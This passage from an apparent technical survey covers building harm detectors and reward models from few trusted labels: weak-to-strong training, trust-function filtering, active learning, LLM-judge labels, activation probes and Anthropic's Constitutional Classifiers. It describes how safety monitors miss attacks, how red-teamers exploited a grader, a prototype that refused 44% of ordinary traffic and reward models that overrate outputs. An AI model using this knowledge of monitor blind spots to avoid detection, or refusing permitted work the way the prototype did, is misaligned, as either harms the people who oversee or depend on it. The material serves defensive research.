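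Developers can also use trusted labels to test whether any model in the student's class comes close to the truth. If a student trained on them does well on held-out cases, its class must contain a good model. Poor performance doesn't rule this out, because the cause could be too little data.

The original theorem did not cover classification. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to a broad family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. They also partly remove the need for convexity by using weighted averages of *k* student models, which adds an error term that disappears as *k* grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the approach to KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ,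 but still assumes convexity.

### When the student learns the teacher's mistakes

All these results require the student to disagree with its teacher. If two classifiers disagree on 2% of cases, their error rates can differ by at most two percentage points. A student that can represent the teacher's mistakes, and has enough data to learn them, will agree with the teacher on all or nearly all cases, so it will gain little or no accuracy.

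Burns and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to each question that stated the teacher's answer, so that the student could easily copy it. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% without the confidence loss, and from about 80% to 5% with it. In another test, the student barely improved on labels generated by a simple rule that it could reproduce exactly, but it did much better than equally accurate labels with random errors.

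The LLM judge that misses harmful stories is closer to the first case. A capable student can easily recognise a story, so it can easily learn the false rule that requests written as stories are harmless.

Students often learn the useful pattern before they learn the teacher's mistakes. In the reward modelling experiments with large gaps between teacher and student, the student's accuracy rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping training at the point of highest accuracy on true labels raised the PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 points on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues call this cheating because their setting assumes no true labels are available, but a developer with a small trusted set could use it to decide when to stop.

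Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse this process in a small nonlinear network trained by gradient descent. Their data contain easy and hard signals, and the teacher can only guess on examples with hard signals alone. They prove that, with plenty of data, the student can reach almost zero error on new examples while disagreeing with many of its training labels. When they kept training until the student fitted every label, its error rose to nearly the teacher's level. The result also needs enough examples that contain both signals, which agrees with the work on overlap examples.

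Training on more weak labels can remove a student's advantage over its teacher. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, prove for a wide family of losses that a student that perfectly fits unlimited weak labels falls back to the teacher's level. In their experiments, some alternatives to cross-entropy consistently produced better students, but none of these losses prevents that fallback.

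Experiments in which a small model stands in for a human may be too optimistic. In the 2023 tests, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors, perhaps because they had been trained very little on predicting small models' outputs. Language models are trained far more on predicting what people write, and Burns and colleagues warn that future models may find human mistakes much easier to imitate. The 2023 students may also have had an unfair advantage, since their pretraining data probably included material similar to the test questions. The AlexNet test avoids this problem because the student had not seen any image labels beforehand. Weak-to-strong training can also fail when the model is used on data that differ from its training data, which a later section covers.

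### Relabelling instead of copying

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) argue that plain training on weak labels is the wrong procedure. They treat a strong model as a mixture of many ways of responding, which they call concepts. The weak labels show which concept the developer wants, but they also contain the weak model's mistakes, and plain training teaches the strong model both.

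One remedy is to hold the student close to its original state during training. In their model, this leaves an error of at least

[1/(1 + *η*)]² × teacher's squared bias + [*η*/(1 + *η*)]² × original model's squared bias,

where *η* sets how strongly training pulls the student back. A small *η* keeps the teacher's mistakes and a large one keeps the original model's unwanted behaviour. If both squared biases are 1, the best choice is *η* = 1, which still leaves an error of at least 0.5.

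Somerstep and colleagues instead put a few weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt, ask it to answer the remaining questions afresh, and then train it on its new answers. The examples only have to show which concept is wanted. In their theoretical model, the chance of picking the wrong concept falls exponentially as the number of examples grows.

One experiment used a weak model's answers to train a stronger model to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model answered like a pirate but wrongly named John Wayne. GPT-3.5, given other pirate answers as examples, also answered like a pirate but correctly named Paul Newman. In tests of mathematical reasoning, training GPT-3.5 directly on weak labels often made it substantially worse than before training, while training it on answers it had generated from weak examples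 improved it. The gains were small for GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model.

Both sides of the argument can be right because they use different baselines. Charikar and colleagues compare the student with its teacher, while Somerstep and colleagues compare it with the same strong model before training. Suppose the teacher is a small detector with 60% accuracy, the student reaches 78% and the ceiling is 90%. The PGR is a respectable 60%, but if the strong model was already 80% accurate when given only the written policy, training on the weak labels made it worse. Anyone building a harm detector should therefore also test the strong model before training it.

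Like the unsupervised methods in the previous section, relabelling works only if the strong model already has the concept the developer wants. The model is likely to have the concept of a pirate voice or school mathematics, but it is less certain to have the concept of harm in a company's own policy.

### A few good labels or many poor ones

Developers can usually choose how much to spend on each label. If errors are random, the data multiplier from the section on flip rates is the number of weak labels needed to match one correct label. With balanced classes and a 20% flip rate, it is 1/0.6², or about 2.8. One expert check at the attorneys' rate costs $100, which would also buy 100 crowd labels at a dollar each, equivalent to about 36 correct ones. Random errors alone would therefore rarely justify paying for experts.

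Systematic errors change the calculation, because only better labels can correct them.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice on language tasks from the 2023 experiments. In one situation, it was best to spend the whole budget on many low-quality labels, and in another, on fewer high-quality ones. In a third, a mixture gave higher accuracy at a lower cost than either kind alone. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt during training raised accuracy by up to five percentage points for the same budget, because it made better use of the model's existing knowledge.

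An experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests one way to combine weak labels with true ones. On some of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained on a model's activations with true labels was right 72% of the time. Accuracy rose to 78% when they trained the whole model on weak labels before fitting the classifier with true labels. Training the whole model on true labels gave 82%. The weak labels evidently made the true distinction easier to find in the activations, even though the model's own answers still reflected some of the teacher's mistakes. This method could suit a developer with few trusted labels, since a linear classifier has far fewer parameters to fit than a whole network.

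### Trust functions

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, keep plain training but filter the labels first. A trust function is a probe that reads the teacher's activations and estimates the probability that its answer is right. The method has five steps:

1. Run the teacher on a large set of questions with known answers, and mark each of its answers right or wrong.
2. Record the teacher's activations in its last layer at the final word or word fragment of each answer.
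3. Train a small neural network to predict from those activations whether the answer was right.
4. Run the teacher on the unlabelled questions and use the network to score its answers.
5. Keep the answers with the highest scores and train the student on them.

The most striking result comes from multiple-choice questions, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and a 13-billion-parameter student, both from the OLMo 2 family of open models. The table shows the student's average accuracy on five tests.

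| Student's training | Accuracy | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 12% |
| Weak labels chosen by the teacher's confidence, with examples in the prompt | 77.9% | 55% |
| Weak labels chosen by the trust function | 80.9% | 96% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 100% |

"Gain recovered" is measured from the untrained student's accuracy, as Somerstep and colleagues recommend, whereas PGR is measured from the teacher's. The teacher was right on only 43.1% of questions, so by PGR even the untrained student would have recovered 81% of the gap.

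The 96% may overstate how well the method handles new questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the trust function on about 100,000 questions from a test called MMLU. It then separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly on three of the five target tests (OpenBookQA and two versions of ARC), with an AUC of at least 0.996. On the other two, SciQ and SocialIQA, the AUC was only 0.78 and 0.69. Overlapping data is a likely explanation for the gap. MMLU's only training set of that size was compiled from other tests, including ARC and OpenBookQA, so the trust function may have learned from the true answers to some of the questions it later scored.

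A test on mathematics problems avoids this overlap. The trust function was trained on GSM8K problems and then filtered a teacher's answers to the harder MATH problems. Training a Llama student on weak labels chosen at random lowered its accuracy from 45.8% to 43.0%, while training it on the filtered labels raised its accuracy to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% reached with true labels. The results in chess were mixed. Qwen students often did better with filtered labels than with true ones, while the 13-billion-parameter OLMo student recovered 76% of the gain, compared with 70% without filtering.

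The filter can also be used in a chain, where each student becomes the next teacher. In chess, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student trained this way reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest teacher.

The method needs many trusted labels, though they can come from a related task. In chess, a trust function's AUC rose from 0.76 with 100 labelled examples to 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The related task must also have the same format. A trust function trained on chess had an AUC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing. A developer building a harm detector might train a trust function on an older policy with plentiful labels and apply it to a newer policy, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not test harm detection or reward modelling. SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, is perhaps their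 closest test to judging harm, and it had the lowest AUC.

A filter may also discard the cases that a detector most needs. In chess, filtering favoured easier puzzles. If it did the same with harmful requests, it would keep the obvious ones and drop the unusual ones. A filter can detect systematic errors, such as the judge's errors on stories, only if the labelled source data include examples of them.

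A few trusted labels from the new task can help to set the filter's threshold. If experts check *n* of the labels that the filter keeps at a fixed threshold and find a share *r* of them wrong, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true share is at most

*r* + √(ln(1/*δ*)/2*n*).

To show with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the kept labels are wrong, the developer needs about 150 checks, even if every check confirms the label. A developer who tries several thresholds on the same checks needs a stricter bound.

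When harm is rare, this check should cover the "harmful" labels separately, since almost every "harmless" label is right. Checking 150 kept "harmful" labels would cost $15,000 at the attorneys' rate. The check would limit false alarms in the student's training data, but harmful requests that the teacher had labelled harmless would remain.

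## Building a harm detector from expert checks and machine labels

Developers who build harm detectors usually combine several of the methods described so far, in roughly this order:

1. Write a policy that defines what counts as harmful.
2. Gather examples from real traffic, or have a language model generate them.
3. Choose which examples experts will check.
4. Have an LLM judge label the rest.
5. Remove or recheck labels that look wrong.
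6. Train the detector and set its threshold.

Early errors carry through to later steps. If the LLM judge misses harmful stories, the detector learns to miss them too, and a test labelled by the same judge counts those misses as correct.

### Writing the policy and gathering examples

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built a moderation system for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The team split the broad categories by severity, because annotators disagree less about narrower categories. They also held regular sessions on borderline cases.

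They also changed how they audited the annotators. When harm is rare, annotators who miss all of it still agree with an auditor nearly all the time. So for each category, auditors checked ten random examples that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model had scored above 50%. The second ten can reveal harm that annotators missed, but only if the model scored it above 50%.

Only 0.04% of the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled included self-harm, and 0.017% included hateful threats. They started with public datasets and text generated by GPT-3, but these were poor substitutes for real traffic. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and close to the base rate for a useless one. The table shows how this area changed on real traffic as they added data.

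| Training data | Hateful content | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The synthetic examples targeted known mistakes about hate, which may be why they did little to improve detection of self-harm. In another test, Markov and colleagues generated twice as many synthetic examples as they had labelled examples, and assumed each belonged to the class requested in its prompt. Adding these examples made the detector worse.

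### Active learning

In active learning, the developer uses the current detector to choose the cases whose labels should improve it most. The ideal saving in labels is easiest to see when an existing score ranks requests perfectly, so that every request above some unknown cut-off is harmful and every request below it is harmless. In that case, 300 random labels are enough for an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, by the earlier formula for a single threshold.

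A developer can get the same information from nine labels by ranking the 300 requests by score and having an expert check the middle one first. If it is harmful, so is everything above it, and the cut-off lies below. Each check halves the remaining range, so nine checks settle all 300 labels. At the attorneys' rate of $100 a check, the cost falls from $30,000 to $900. Reaching an error rate of 0.1% takes 3,000 random labels but 12 chosen this way. In general, the number of labels needed for an error rate of *ε* grows with log(1/*ε*) instead of 1/*ε*.

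Wrong answers remove much of this saving, because a single mistake sends the search into the wrong half. If experts are wrong 10% of the time, all nine answers are right only 39% of the time. Asking several experts about each case solves this with fairly few extra labels when their errors are random and independent. But experts tend to disagree most about borderline cases, which are the cases the search selects.

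Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1, and an expert is right with probability 0.5 + *d* about a request at distance *d* from the cut-off. At a distance of 0.25, a majority of nine independent experts is right 95% of the time. At 0.01, the same accuracy requires about 6,800 experts. Active learning still reduces the number of labels needed to locate the cut-off to within *ε*, but that number no longer grows logarithmically. Without further assumptions, it grows as 1/*ε*² with active learning and 1/*ε*³ with randomly chosen cases.

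The search also works only if all the harmful requests are at one end of the scale. If they made up 1% of traffic and filled a narrow band somewhere in the middle, each harmless result would reveal almost nothing about where the band was. Finding the first harmful request would take about 100 checks, about as many as random sampling. Active learning therefore saves the most checks on harms that the current detector already partly recognises.

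### OpenAI's and Google's experiments

Markov and colleagues selected some cases at random, some because the model scored them above a threshold, and some because their scores were closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain. To test this mixture, they started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, the current model scored 500,000 samples of real traffic, and they chose about 2,000 of these to label.

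About 40% of the chosen samples had at least one harmful label, compared with 3.4% of random ones. Each harm category was 10 to 22 times as common among the chosen samples. Hateful threats rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, so 6,000 labeled samples would include about 40 of them instead of two. Models trained on the chosen samples also improved more in every category than models trained on random ones, with gains of up to tenfold for rare categories.

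The random samples must stay in the mixture because the other two rules depend on the model's scores. If the model scores harmful stories near zero, neither rule will select them. Suppose harmful stories make up one request in 1,000 and 500 of each round's 2,000 samples are random. Experts would then see one harmful story among the random samples every two rounds on average.

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a different selection rule that Google used to find policy-breaking ads:

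1. A prompted language model labels a large set of ads, for example as clickbait or harmless.
2. The developer clusters the ads in each class separately and looks for clusters that overlap.
3. In the overlaps, the developer finds pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sends them to experts. If there are too many, pairs that cover more of the data take priority.
4. Half of the process's purpose is testing, so some expert labels go into an evaluation set and the rest are used to fine-tune the model, which then labels the ads again.

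Krause and Chang compared this with training on about 100,000 crowd labels. They used 250 to 450 expert-labelled training examples, depending on the task. The table shows each model's agreement with experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement).

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Crowd labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 |
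| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The smaller model gained almost nothing, though it did as well with a few hundred labels as with 100,000. The larger model improved by 55–65%, but no model matched the level of agreement between experts, which was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing cases well. The expert data also differed from the crowd data in label quality and class balance, with about 40% positive examples instead of 5%. A test with expert labels on random ads, or crowd labels on the selected ads, would have separated these effects. The evaluation cases came from the same selection process, so the scores describe performance on confusing ads, not on ordinary traffic.

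Using fewer labels may not save much money. Two experts rated each example, so 450 examples would cost $90,000 at $100 a check, compared with $100,000 for 100,000 crowd labels at $1 each. Ad reviewers are probably cheaper than attorneys, but at these prices the main benefit of expert labels is a better detector.

Krause and Chang found that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' kappa was above 0.8. If 40% of examples are positive, a kappa of 0.8 means two experts agree on about 90% of cases. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's mental-health answers agreed on 71–77%, which would be a kappa of 0.4–0.5 at the same class balance. For harms of that kind, a few hundred expert labels might not be enough.

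### Machine labels and filters

Google has also used a small set of human labels to train a teacher that labels much more data. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) describe a detector for ads that are offensive only when shown with a particular search, such as an ad for a "night out" dress beside a search for an eight-year-old's graduation dress. They began with ads that people had labelled offensive and linked them to ads with similar images or landing pages. They then spread the "offensive" label along these links, which gave them a larger pool from which to draw borderline cases.

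People labelled several thousand of these cases to train a large Gemini model. This model, the teacher, then labelled millions more, which Kumar and colleagues used to train a student model small enough to check about 100 billion pairs of searches and ads a day. The researchers drew examples from ads users had seen and from ads existing filters had rejected. Without the rejected ads, the new detector would not have learned about harm the old filters were catching.

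In a live experiment, the student reduced the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% at the same false positive rate. Another Gemini model evaluated the results. When this evaluator disagreed with subject experts on difficult cases, a panel of policy experts sided with the evaluator more often. Kumar and colleagues gave the evaluator a different architecture from the teacher to reduce shared errors, but Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to make similar errors. The evidence doesn't depend on the evaluator alone, because the student also more than doubled the previous detector's area under the precision-recall curve on a test set labelled by people.

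Developers can also use language models to filter existing labels. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a detector trained on 54.1 million examples, most of them from public datasets with different policies and many wrong labels. A language model relabelled the public data, and the developers dropped examples where its label disagreed with the original.

This filter removes random errors well but can make systematic errors worse. Suppose human annotators correctly label 80% of harmful requests of every kind, and the developer filters their labels with the judge from earlier sections, which recognises 99% of ordinary harmful requests but only 10% of harmful stories. If the two make independent mistakes, this is what happens to 1,000 requests of each type:

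| Type of harmful request | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 792 | 2 | 20% | 0.3% |
| Story | 80 | 180 | 20% | 69% |

The filter turns mostly correct labels on stories into mostly wrong ones because it discards the examples that would have corrected the judge. A developer could avoid this by sending experts a sample of the disagreements before deleting them.

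Markov and colleagues used a similar method for OpenAI's system. They split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to check the labels in the other. Auditors reviewed a random sample of the disagreements, and if more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, annotators relabelled every disputed example. This process can preserve a correct label that the model disputes, but it will miss an error that appears consistently in both halves, because both models learn it.

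*Shieldstral* also reduces the need for new labels when a policy changes. The developer states the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and the model returns a score. During training, the same text appears with a question about the harm it contains and another about a closely related harm, so the model has to learn the difference. It reached an F1 of 91.3% on harm categories designed separately from the training ones, though language models also generated that test.

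### Reflection AI's cyber-misuse probe

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe entirely on labels from an LLM judge. The probe reads the activations of Beam, Reflection AI's large language model, and updates a harm score at every token (a word or word fragment). It has about 350,000 parameters, so it adds very little computation.

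The judge labels parts of a conversation instead of the whole:

1. A language model divides the conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation.
2. The judge works through a fixed graph of policy questions about each chunk, using the conversation up to that point.
3. When an answer is uncertain, the process moves to more specific questions or follows both branches.
4. The chunk receives a label only if every endpoint reached gives the same verdict. Otherwise it remains as context but has no direct effect on training.

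Abstaining in this way can remove uncertain labels, but the judge almost never abstained. It left 99 of about 117,000 request and assistance chunks in the test data without a label, fewer than one in 1,000. Abstaining also can't remove a consistent mistake, since all the branches would agree on the wrong answer.

The training set had about 1.04 million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations. Just over half of the conversations came from deployment, and the rest were synthetic or came from vendors. Labelling chunks helped the probe locate harm. Alfano and colleagues measured this with a partial AUC that covers only false positive rates below 10% and is scaled so that 0.5 is chance. In one matched comparison, a probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.90 at finding harmful requests, while one trained on a single label per conversation scored 0.65. But the probe trained on conversation labels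 was slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, at 0.96 against 0.94.

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor. The monitor was Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that received the written policy and scored each chunk in a single call. The table shows results at thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set.

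| Test | Probe's recall | Probe's false positive rate | Kimi K3's recall | Kimi K3's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks | 93.1% | 10.8% | 72.7% | 7.2% |
| Whole conversations | 94.1% | 5.4% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| Separate requests from an outside benchmark | 78.7% | 5.7% | 75.5% | 2.9% |

The probe flagged more harmless chunks as well as more harmful ones, so the 20-point gap overstates its advantage. It still had the better partial AUC, 0.88 against 0.78. For whole conversations, the gap in recall was only 1.5 points, although it widened to 15 points at a stricter 1% threshold. A developer who wants to interrupt a conversation as soon as it becomes harmful would gain much more from the probe than one who only needs to send harmful conversations to a reviewer.

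The same labelling process, with the same version of the policy, produced the training, validation and main test labels. The test therefore measures how well the probe predicts the judge's verdicts on new conversations. If the judge consistently misses some kind of attack, the test scores the probe as correct when it misses that kind too. Kimi K3 was not trained on the judge's labels, so part of its apparent disadvantage may come from disagreeing with the judge where the judge was wrong.

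Unlike Ovalle and colleagues in their study of Reflection's content detector, Alfano and colleagues do not report how often human reviewers agreed with the judge. The appendix to their probe study describes only an informal inspection. In harmful conversations, the probe flagged 21% of the chunks that the judge had labelled harmless, compared with 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless conversations. When they read some of these flagged chunks, many seemed to contain real harm. This suggests that the probe corrected some of the judge's mistakes, as a student can in weak-to-strong training. But the inspection covered only chunks the probe had flagged, so it could not find harm that both the probe and the judge had missed.

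One of two other tests with labels from elsewhere used CyberSecEval, a benchmark of single requests about cybersecurity. The probe's recall was 78.7%, down from 94.7% for harmful requests in the main test. Its partial AUC was 0.87, below the 0.88–0.89 scored by the three text monitors. The probe was trained on long conversations, so the lower recall could come from the change of format, the change of labels or both.

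The other test used recorded attacks on Beam. An outside company's judge had counted 1,282 of the 15,507 attempts as successful, and Alfano and colleagues replayed those. The probe flagged all but 87, which would have reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. This is strong evidence that the probe has learned more than the habits of a single judge. But the attacker got no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how the probe would perform against someone trying to avoid it.

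### Whether more machine labels help

The probe kept improving as Alfano and colleagues added labels, with no clear plateau at a million chunks. In contrast, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a probe trained on about a quarter of the available data did as well as one trained on more. That probe was trained on probabilities from a larger classifier, though yes-or-no labels worked about equally well.

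The probes' designs may explain the difference. Anthropic's is linear, while Reflection's carries information forward from earlier in the conversation and has more to learn. In Reflection's experiments, a simpler probe without this memory did about as well with 10,000 chunks but gained less from additional data. The tests may also contribute to the difference. Reflection measured agreement with the judge that had supplied the training labels, so some of the continued gain could come from imitating that judge more closely. Anthropic tested its probe on attacks by people and used a different process to decide which attempts had succeeded.

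The source of the examples can matter more than their number. Alfano and colleagues trained one probe on about 325,000 synthetic chunks and another on a slightly smaller mixture of synthetic, deployment and vendor data. Training on the mixture instead of synthetic data alone raised the partial AUC from 0.70 to 0.84 on deployment and vendor conversations, and lowered it by less than 0.01 on synthetic ones.

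### Generating labelled examples from written rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts expert judgement into a policy instead of labels on individual examples. The policy, called a "constitution", lists harmful and harmless categories of content. For chemical weapons, it classes explaining school chemistry as harmless and acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful. A language model without safety training generates requests and answers for each category, and another model removes accidental refusals. The developers then translate and paraphrase the examples to vary them, and add harmless text collected from contractors.

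Each example's label is the category that the model was asked to write about. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI used the same method to label the synthetic data that made their detector worse. Anthropic had much better generating models and filtered their output, whereas OpenAI added synthetic data to a large, carefully labelled set that already worked well. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that more training data and more kinds of variation generally improved detection. Labels can still be wrong when the generator's output doesn't match the requested category, and the examples cover only the forms of harm that the generator produces.

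The system with classifiers blocked 95% of attack attempts held out from training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Adding the classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. An earlier prototype resisted more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

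Machine grading was a weak point here too. A language model decided whether an attack had succeeded by comparing the answer with a checklist of expected content. Sharma and colleagues found that, in the highest-scoring attacks on the prototype, participants had mostly exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers. Many of the answers they obtained were less useful than their scores indicated, so the test probably overstated some of the system's failures.

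### Setting the threshold

Setting the threshold by a false positive limit, as described earlier, requires a large sample of harmless examples but no harmful ones. The sample must be large because, at a limit of 0.1%, only about ten of 10,000 harmless examples will score above the threshold. Anthropic set its second-generation classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

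Using unlabelled traffic to set a detector's false positive rate is safe only when harm is much rarer than the chosen rate. If 0.005% of conversations are harmful, a detector that flags 0.1% of all traffic has a false positive rate between 0.095% and 0.1%. But if 1% are harmful, a detector that flags 0.1% of traffic must miss at least 90% of them. Harmful requests about nuclear and biological weapons are probably rare enough in ordinary chats for the method to work, but harassment may not be.

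The second generation also uses two thresholds. A first stage that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. In one version, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage. The first stage can have a high false positive rate because it doesn't refuse anything. Its threshold must still be low enough to catch nearly all harm, since the second stage only checks what the first one passes on. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, overall recall is about 90%.

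Anthropic's final design uses a probe as the first stage and combines it with a separate classifier in the second. Google DeepMind also pairs probes with language models for Gemini. In Anthropic's tests, the probe and classifier together beat either one alone. They also beat a pair of separate classifiers, whose scores were more closely correlated. Anthropic chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which favours the combinations, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and classifier. Gorbett and colleagues found that probes' errors were no more independent than those in models' text answers, so the benefit of adding a probe may depend on the task and on how the developer trains the detectors.

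Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added about 1% to computing costs. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts to break it, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the first-generation system. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none, so the lower count is only modest evidence that the new system is more robust. The evidence that it reduced computing costs and refusals is much stronger.

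### Adapting to a new kind of harm

Generated examples can also help when experts have verified only one case of a new attack. Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had a language model produce many variants of each new example and used them to retrain a classifier. With one example of each attack strategy, this cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of a separate set of less similar attacks by a factor of more than 15. The results depended heavily on the number and quality of the variants. A developer could combine this method with active learning by sending experts the unusual cases and generating variants of any they confirm. The developer would still need the random checks to find attacks that the current detector scores as harmless.

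## Reward models trained on few trusted comparisons

Random errors in a reward model's comparisons are easier to handle than those in a harm detector's labels, because one flip rate is usually enough to describe them. But a developer who selects high-scoring outputs also selects those the reward model overrates, so a rare error can do far more damage than you would expect from the model's average accuracy.

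### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let *r*(A) and *r*(B) be the scores of two answers to the same question, and let Δ = *r*(A) − *r*(B). The probability that a labeller prefers A is

σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

In the earlier example about ibuprofen and warfarin, the careful answer scored 1.8 and the wrong one −0.4. The gap is 2.2, so the model predicts that labellers will choose the careful answer 90% of the time.

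Training minimises the average of ℓ(Δ) = −ln σ(Δ), where Δ is now the score of the answer labelled better minus the score of the other. The loss is 0.11 if the label marks the careful answer as better and 2.31 if it marks the wrong one. A model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693.

The formula allows for honest disagreement about answers with similar scores. If two scores differ by 0.2, 45% of labels will favour the lower-scoring answer. A flip rate adds mistakes that occur however large the gap is.

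### Correcting for random flips

If each label is reversed with probability *η*, regardless of the answers, labels favour A with probability *η* + (1 − 2*η*)σ(Δ). At *η* = 0.25, the probability that a label favours the careful answer falls from 90% to 70%, and a reward model fitted to the labels scores the two answers 0.85 apart instead of 2.2. Labels still favour the better answer more than half the time, so the model can learn the right order with enough data.

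Ranking answers correctly is enough for many purposes. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers training a language model to earn a higher reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. It proves that any reward that ranks all answers correctly leads to a better model than the original. Smaller gaps between rewards still matter, because the same penalty then keeps the model closer to the original.

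A developer who knows *η* can restore the gaps. The corrected loss ℓ̃ should equal the ordinary loss on average, whichever answer is truly better:

(1 − *η*)ℓ̃(Δ) + *η*ℓ̃(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ),

(1 − *η*)ℓ̃(−Δ) + *η*ℓ̃(Δ) = ℓ(−Δ).

Multiplying the first line by 1 − *η* and the second by *η*, then subtracting, removes ℓ̃(−Δ) and leaves

ℓ̃(Δ) = [(1 − *η*)ℓ(Δ) − *η*ℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2*η*).

This is the classifier correction from an earlier section, in the case where both flip rates are equal. At *η* = 0.25, each label contributes 1.5 times its ordinary loss minus 0.5 times the loss for the opposite label.

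For the Bradley–Terry loss, ℓ(−Δ) equals ℓ(Δ) + Δ, so the corrected loss at a 25% label error rate simplifies to ℓ(Δ) − 0.5Δ, which keeps falling as the gap Δ grows. A model large enough to memorise every label, right or wrong, could therefore lower its training loss without limit, so the developer has to stop training early or restrict the model in some other way.

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) applies a flip-rate correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In tests with Llama-2-7b, GPT-4 chose the corrected model's outputs significantly more often than those of plain DPO. The correction also outperformed label smoothing, a common heuristic that adds some of the opposite label's loss where the correction subtracts it.

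A symmetric loss removes the need to know *η*. For such a loss, ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) always equals the same constant *K*, so a flipped label costs *K* − ℓ(Δ) and

average loss on noisy labels = *ηK* + (1 − 2*η*) × average loss on correct labels.

With a loss such as 1/(1 + e^Δ), where Δ is the score of the answer labelled better minus the score of the other, the model with the lowest loss on noisy labels also has the lowest loss on correct ones. This loss never exceeds 1, so no single wrong label can dominate training. But it is lowest at an infinite gap between the scores even when labellers split 60–40, so the size of the gap no longer indicates how much better an answer is.

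Some labellers favour whichever answer comes first. Nishimori and colleagues show that shuffling the order turns these one-sided errors into a single flip rate that applies whichever answer comes first. If the first answer is better in 80% of pairs, and labellers get all of those right but half of the others wrong, the flip rate after shuffling is 10%. The argument works only if an answer's position is unrelated to its content. Nishimori and colleagues also mention labellers who favour GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. Shuffling can't make those errors random, because a reward model can learn to recognise GPT-4's style.

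### A shared taste for long answers

Now let labellers judge quality *q* correctly but also like length *L*. They prefer A with probability

σ(*q*_A − *q*_B + *b*(*L*_A − *L*_B)),

where *b* measures how much they like length. This is exactly a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is *q* + *bL*. A reward model can fit these labels perfectly, and it will also do well on held-out labels from the same people. If *b* is 0.5 per hundred words, an answer that is better by 1 but 300 words shorter loses 62% of its comparisons. More labels only make the reward model more certain of the wrong order.

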